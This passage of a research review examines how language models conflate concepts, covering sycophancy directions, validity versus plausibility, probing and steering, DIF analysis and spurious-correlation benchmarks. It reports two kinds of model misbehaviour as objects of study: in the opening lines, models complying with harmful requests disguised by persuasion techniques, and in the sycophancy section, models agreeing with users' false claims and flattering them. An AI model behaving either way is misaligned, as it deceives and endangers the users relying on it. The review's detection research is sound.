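The distinction also helps detect harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse. Qwen2 complied with a set of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, but a detector based on its harmfulness activations correctly classified 75% of them. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, correctly classified 17.8%.

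### Agreement and flattery

Agreeing with a user's false claim looks the same as agreeing with a true one. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared these two kinds of agreement, and flattery, on arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. Flattery had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the rate of the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. The behaviours separated less cleanly elsewhere, such as in Llama 3.1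 8B, where steering flattery changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the claim is true, which is a possible confound. The "sycophantic" direction could simply be a direction for false statements, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave its relation to honesty open. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides some evidence against this interpretation. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on several other kinds of truth and falsehood failed to detect sycophantic lies. Such probes did much better in models without chat training, so chat training may move the directions apart.

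### Logical validity and plausibility

The clearest case of a model merging two concepts internally involves logical validity and plausibility. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave ten Qwen and Gemma models 1,280 short arguments, half with true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half with false ones. Qwen2.5 32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, its accuracy was 35 percentage points higher when the conclusion's truth matched the argument's validity.

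The directions for validity and plausibility had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 for two control concepts. Steering along either direction changed many of the model's verdicts about the other concept. Across models and prompts, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with about 5.6 points more bias.

Part of the overlap may come from the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted arguments by the model's own verdicts, and a biased model calls more plausible arguments valid, which makes the two directions more similar. But the labels can't explain all of it. When Qwen3 14B reasoned step by step, its bias fell to 1.4 points, so its verdicts hardly depended on plausibility, yet the cosine was still at least 0.48. "Valid" and "true" may also share a general direction for approval. The control concepts, which concerned harmfulness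 and whether one category contains another, don't fully rule this out.

The two concepts are also only partly merged. At the most effective layer, adding a vector for the average difference between the two tasks cut Qwen2.5 32B's bias from 35 points to 7 without lowering its accuracy.

### Combining answers and activations

Answers and activations can agree or disagree about whether a model has merged two concepts:

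| | Representations separable | Representations not separable |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers merged** | The distinction is available but unused | The model may lack the distinction, or the probe is too weak |
| **Answers separate** | The distinction is available and probably used | The probe missed it, or the model draws it by another route |

A questionnaire can't show whether a model that gives merged answers still represents the concepts separately, because HTMT would be high either way. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found a mild example of merged answers with separable representations in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model during conversations to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was, and built a probe for each state. The average correlation between the four ratings was 0.23, compared with −0.10 between the probe scores before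 the question and 0.02 at the start of the answer. A rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, and chance alone would give 8. A habit of choosing high numbers could produce this pattern. If so, a different answer format might be enough to recover the distinction.

If neither answers nor activations separate the concepts, it is more likely that the model really confuses them. The validity study comes closest to this case. But a probe that finds no distinction doesn't prove that the model represents the concepts the same way, just as a non-significant difference between groups doesn't prove that the groups are the same. The researcher should at least show that the same kind of probe, with the same number of examples, can separate another pair of similar concepts.

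When both are separate, there is little reason to suspect conflation on the cases tested. Qwen3 30B without steering is an example of this for true and false claims, because it agreed with almost none of the false ones.

When Qwen3 14B reasoned step by step, it came close to giving separate answers for distinct concepts without having separable representations of them at the final token. The distinction apparently came from the written reasoning rather than from those activations. A linear probe can also miss a distinction that the model represents nonlinearly or at another token.

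### What each kind of evidence supports

| | Tests of answers | Probes | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Any model that answers | The model's activations | The ability to change activations |
| **Sample** | Personas, texts or models | Labelled texts in which the concepts come apart | Prompts with known ordinary answers |
| **Error control** | Confidence intervals, equivalence margins, balanced items | New texts, control labels, confounds set against the concept | Random directions of the same length |
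| **What success supports** | Answers overlap more than the reference | The activations contain the distinction | The direction can change the answers |
| **What remains open** | Why they overlap | Whether the model uses it | Whether ordinary answers depend on it |

The main practical obstacle to probing is access to a model's internals. The probing studies in this section used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The strongest models are closed, so outsiders can test only their answers.

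Error control is also less settled for probes than for questionnaires. There is no accepted cosine above which two concepts count as merged, and a researcher who tries 60 layers and reports only the best one will exaggerate the result. Steering can be checked against random directions. In the two models where Martorell and Bianchi did this, with 20 random directions per model, only four of the eight probe directions changed the ratings more than every random one did.

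### Running both on the same items

To study diligence and helpfulness together, a researcher would first describe employees with all four combinations of the two traits, using their actions and not the trait words. People would rate the same employees as a reference. The model would answer each questionnaire item in a separate conversation, and the researcher would save its activations just before each answer. The researcher would then train the probes on half of the employees and test them on the other half.

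The researcher could then estimate the correlation between the traits separately in the human ratings, the model's answers and the probe scores. Several probes per trait, each trained on different texts, could serve as the items of a scale, so that the same correction for unreliability applies to all three correlations. Steering the model along the diligence direction would show whether this also changes its helpfulness answers.

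No published study seems to have done all of this. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, come closest. They gave 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 a student's answers to one questionnaire and had them answer six others as that student. The 272 Taiwanese students had completed all seven, so the correlations between 16 subscales in the models' answers could be compared with those in the students' answers. The correlations were about 1.5 times as strong in the largest model's answers as in the students'. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, they were still 1.2 to 1.4 times as strong after correction for unreliability in the students' answers.

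Hsu and colleagues also used probes to predict the responses from activations. The correlations between these predictions were 1.4 to 1.8 times the human ones, even in small models whose answers showed much weaker correlations than the students' did. These high correlations may come from the probes rather than from a merger hidden inside the small models, because a noisy probe can make two traits look merged. On simulated data with the human correlations built in, the same procedure inflated those correlations by up to about half when the data were noisy.

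The study compared the overall pattern of correlations and was not designed to test whether any particular pair of traits had merged. Its probes were also trained on data from real students, whose traits correlate, so the data didn't fully separate those traits. Adding invented students with every combination of two traits would fix this without a new survey.

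## How do spurious-correlation benchmarks compare?

Nobody can tell what a diligence probe has learned if every diligent employee in its training data is also helpful. Image classifiers have the same problem. If nearly all the gulls in a set of training photographs are over water, a classifier can label them correctly by recognising the water. Researchers call such a link between a label and an irrelevant feature a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on it conflates the bird with the background, because its answers about the bird depend partly on what is behind it.

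Testing the classifier on more photographs from the same source won't reveal that it relies on a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about detectors of fake news and sarcasm, where the shortcut was text length. Randomly splitting one dataset leaves the shortcut equally present in the training and test data. Benchmark designers therefore keep the correlation in the training data and break it in the test data.

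### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The classic example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds were on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds were in a forest. In the test images, each type of bird appeared equally often on water and on land, which gives four combinations of bird and background.

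A standard neural network learned to classify all the training images correctly. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the worst of the four cells, was only 60.0%. The average hides the problem because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each cell by its share of the training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) showed waterbirds on land. If that was the worst cell, its 40% error rate lowered the average by about half a percentage point.

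The same thing happens with text. In one collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" were common in sentences that contradicted their partner. BERT, an early language model, judged 82.5% of the pairs correctly on average, but only 65.7% in the group where it did worst.

A skewed training set is useful only if the researcher trains the model. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that it reveals little about a model already trained on a large part of the web. The test images can still be used on such a model. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, had an average accuracy of 75.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% on Waterbirds without any training on it. The low figure alone doesn't prove that CLIP relied on the background, because a model that predicts "landbird" too often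 will do badly on waterbirds on any background. To test whether it did, researchers have to compare its accuracy on the same type of bird across the two backgrounds.

General ability does little to stop vision-language models from relying on spurious correlations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead a model about the type of car. Parameter count correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, but at only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86%.

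### Counterfactual pairs

The four cells contain different birds, and some birds are harder to recognise than others. A counterfactual pair removes this difference by showing the same bird twice and changing only the background. The profile swaps in the Lithuanian survey used the same design, changing an employee's gender or job role instead of the background.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, define the goal for language models. Let x and x′ be two prompts that differ only in the suspect feature, and let H(Y) be the substance of a response Y, meaning its conclusions, advice, assumptions and tone. The model is invariant if

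p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

for every h. Using H means that harmless differences in wording, such as a changed pronoun, don't count. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. These labels serve as the reference.

The edit itself can also disturb a model, for example by leaving an unnatural outline around the bird. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) controlled for this by swapping one background for another of the same type. The researchers also resampled whole birds when calculating confidence intervals, because several images of one bird are not independent, just as repeated runs of one chatbot are not.

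Background swaps changed the models' margin, which is the gap between the scores of the two possible answers. If a model answers only when its margin exceeds a threshold, the background can affect which images it answers as well as what it answers. With the threshold set so that three models would answer about 80% of images, the share answered in the worst-off cell was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share.

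A benchmark that records only right and wrong answers can miss a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer factual questions and maths problems using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Every factual question in training carried an irrelevant tag, such as one that looked like a web index number. When the researchers added this tag to school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, up from 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.4% to 83.0%.

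### How recent models score

A common test for language models adds an irrelevant condition to a maths problem, such as the colour of the apples in a question about their price. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with five maths benchmarks. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested models that also read images. It used 554 pairs of images in which the second has an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked models to count that part. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used similar images with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged puma is an animal with four legs.

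| Test | Original items | Changed items |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant condition, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.4% | 66.4% |
| Irrelevant condition, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 46.1% |
| Counting parts, average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Counting parts, Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Counting parts, people | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions, average of several models | 100% | 25.1% |

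The maths result could be an artefact if some of the added conditions accidentally changed the right answer. Few of them can have, because the 32-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% on the problems with added conditions after Fu and colleagues edited its weights to suppress the effect of irrelevant conditions. Both models in the table are small by current standards, so stronger ones may well lose less accuracy.

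The counting result is harder to dismiss because in 77% of the errors on changed images, the model gave the usual number for that animal or object. Random errors would do so about a third of the time, since three of the four options are wrong. The models seem to identify a rabbit, for example, and answer from learned facts about rabbits instead of counting. Most of the tests ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on changed images by only 3.8 points. The human figures somewhat overstate how accurate one person would be, since each is a majority vote of 25 people.

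The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence because the right answer is "yes" for the original image and "no" for the changed one, so a model that tends to say yes would produce the same result. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions for this reason. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes them in two of its benchmark's four parts, but counts a case as correct only if the model answers all four questions in it correctly, two with "yes" and two with "no". A model that always says yes scores zero on these cases, and one that guesses at random scores about 6%.

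Six recent models scored between 17.8% and 31.3% on SABRE overall. Lan and colleagues discarded every question that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail in general. SpuriVerse, the benchmark from *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, has the same limitation because it consists of questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The best of 15 models scored 37.9% on it, slightly below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Questions selected this way can show what kinds of mistakes models make, but estimating a failure rate requires questions chosen without looking at any model's answers.

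### The logic of the two tests

A DIF analysis and a benchmark such as Waterbirds both test for conditional independence. If ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given", the conditions are

- DIF: answer ⊥ group | estimated trait
- benchmark: error ⊥ feature | known label

The second condition requires the classifier to make errors on waterbirds equally often whatever the background, and likewise for landbirds.

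Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) show in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that testing specialists had worked out several of machine learning's fairness criteria by the 1970s. One of them, now called separation or equalized odds, appeared in a 1976 article on test fairness. It requires a decision to be independent of a person's group given the true outcome. With two possible labels, the true label and whether the classifier was wrong together determine its decision, so the benchmark's condition is separation with the background in place of the demographic group.

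Spurious-correlation benchmarks and invariance tests differ mainly in what they condition on. The benchmarks use a label that comes from outside the classifier, while invariance tests use a trait estimate that, as Hutchinson and Mitchell note, usually comes from the test under study. A flaw shared by every test item can therefore distort the trait estimate, but it can't affect an external label such as a bird's species.

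A classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies the benchmark's condition, just as it satisfies invariance. Reporting accuracy for each group reveals this failure, because a classifier that calls every bird a waterbird has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### One classifier in four cells

Suppose a classifier has partly learned "water background" instead of "waterbird". A researcher tests it on 100 images in each cell:

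| | Answers "waterbird" | Answers "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 98 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | 60 | 40 |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 60 |
| Landbird on land | 2 | 98 |

If the cells have the same weights as in the Waterbirds training data, the average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%, even though the worst-group accuracy is 60%.

The odds ratio from the section on DIF leads to the same conclusion if we treat the images as respondents, the type of bird as the trait, and the background as the group. A water background multiplies the odds that the classifier answers "waterbird" by (98 × 40) / (2 × 60) = 32.7 for waterbirds, and by the same factor for landbirds. The classifier is then a single test item with very large DIF, and the researcher knows each respondent's trait exactly.

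The background's effect on accuracy shows only when the two types of bird are separated. With both types combined, the classifier is right on 79% of the images with water and 79% of those with land, because the background helps with one type as much as it hurts with the other.

### Images as items, classifiers as respondents

The analysis can also treat each image as an item and many classifiers as the respondents. An image is typical if the bird is on its usual background and atypical if it isn't. Suppose half the classifiers learned from skewed data and have the flaw above, and the other half learned from balanced data and ignore the background.

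The flawed classifiers are right on 98% of typical images and 60% of atypical ones, or 79% overall. Sound classifiers with the same overall score are right on 79% of each kind. The flawed group is therefore 19 points ahead on typical images and 19 points behind on atypical ones, so with enough classifiers, a DIF analysis will flag images of both kinds in opposite directions. The researcher needs to know which training data each classifier had, but doesn't need to suspect the background in advance, because comparing the two sets of flagged images should make the background's role obvious.

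The result depends on which classifiers and images are in the study:

| Classifiers | Images | DIF between the two groups | Accuracy of the flawed classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have the flaw | Typical and atypical | Large, in both directions | 98% and 60% |
| All have the flaw | Typical and atypical | None | 98% and 60% |
| Half have the flaw | Atypical only | None | 60%, with nothing to compare it to |
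| Half have the flaw | Typical only | None | 98% |

In the second row, the groups might be classifiers from two developers who used the same skewed data. The statistical model then treats the atypical images as merely difficult, which hides the flaw. The four-cell benchmark still reveals the flaw because it compares the classifiers' answers with the labels instead of with other classifiers' answers. In the last two rows, every item shares the flaw, and the benchmark can't identify the cause either.

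Both situations occur in practice. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars varied widely between models of similar ability, so a DIF analysis could detect differences between them. In the counting study, every model did worse on the changed images, so comparing one group of models with another would miss whatever they have in common. Adding people as the reference group would help. The researcher could match people and models on the original images, where their scores are closer, and then test the changed images for DIF.

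DIF analysis can also find a flaw that the cells are too coarse to locate. Waterbirds has two kinds of forest, bamboo and broadleaf. If a classifier recognised 30% of the waterbirds in bamboo and 90% of those in broadleaf forest, its accuracy for waterbirds on land would be 60%. The researcher would blame land backgrounds in general, but the images flagged by DIF analysis would mostly show bamboo.

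### What each method needs

Someone must name the confusion before building a benchmark of this kind, because the confusion defines the cells. Automated searches can suggest candidates. *SpurLens* (2025) ranks image features by how much they affect a model's errors. For one model, it found that a bird feeder was the cue most likely to make the model report a bird that wasn't there. *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find such associations without a fixed classification task.

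The labels must also be correct. If 10% of the images in a cell are mislabeled, a perfect classifier scores 90% there and appears to have a weakness. Waterbirds has such errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels. A researcher who only wants to know whether the background changes the answer can use counterfactual pairs without knowing which answer is correct.

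Invariance tests don't need correct answers for questionnaires or ratings, because they use the relationships among the responses. The bird example used labels only to score the images. But these tests do need a measurement model that fits and many respondents, and there may be too few language models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested items from a safety benchmark for DIF between developers. Only OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11) had enough models to compare, and tests on groups that small can detect only very large differences.

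DIF analysis also requires the researcher to choose the groups. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement. Standard item response models assume that a language model with higher ability is more likely to succeed on every item. LSIRM places models and items on a map and includes the distance between them in the calculation, so two equally able models can do well on different items. Researchers can then investigate clusters of items that are close to some models and far from others, without first sorting the models into groups.

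### Which to use first

A researcher who already suspects a particular feature should start with counterfactual pairs. These pairs work with a single model, require no measurement model, and show directly whether the feature changes the answer. The researcher can then measure accuracy in the four cells on natural images or texts to see how much the problem matters outside edited examples.

A researcher with no specific suspicion reverses the order and first looks for unexpected patterns. They use DIF analysis or LSIRM for many models, or factor correlations for one model with many personas or texts. They then form a hypothesis from the flagged items and test it with counterfactual pairs made from new items. Reusing the flagged items would be circular, because they were selected for showing the pattern.

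SpuriVerse was built in a similar way and shows why the last step is necessary. GPT-4o got 11,225 questions about images wrong. When asked to explain its errors, it attributed 1,717 of them to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of those 194, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept a case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present, which left 124.

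Even that test is lenient. Suppose a feature has no effect and each model is right half the time. With ten images of each kind, a model has a 13% chance of showing a 30-point drop by luck. At least one of three models will do so about a third of the time if their errors are independent. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore be accidental, and testing each on a second set of images would show which are real.
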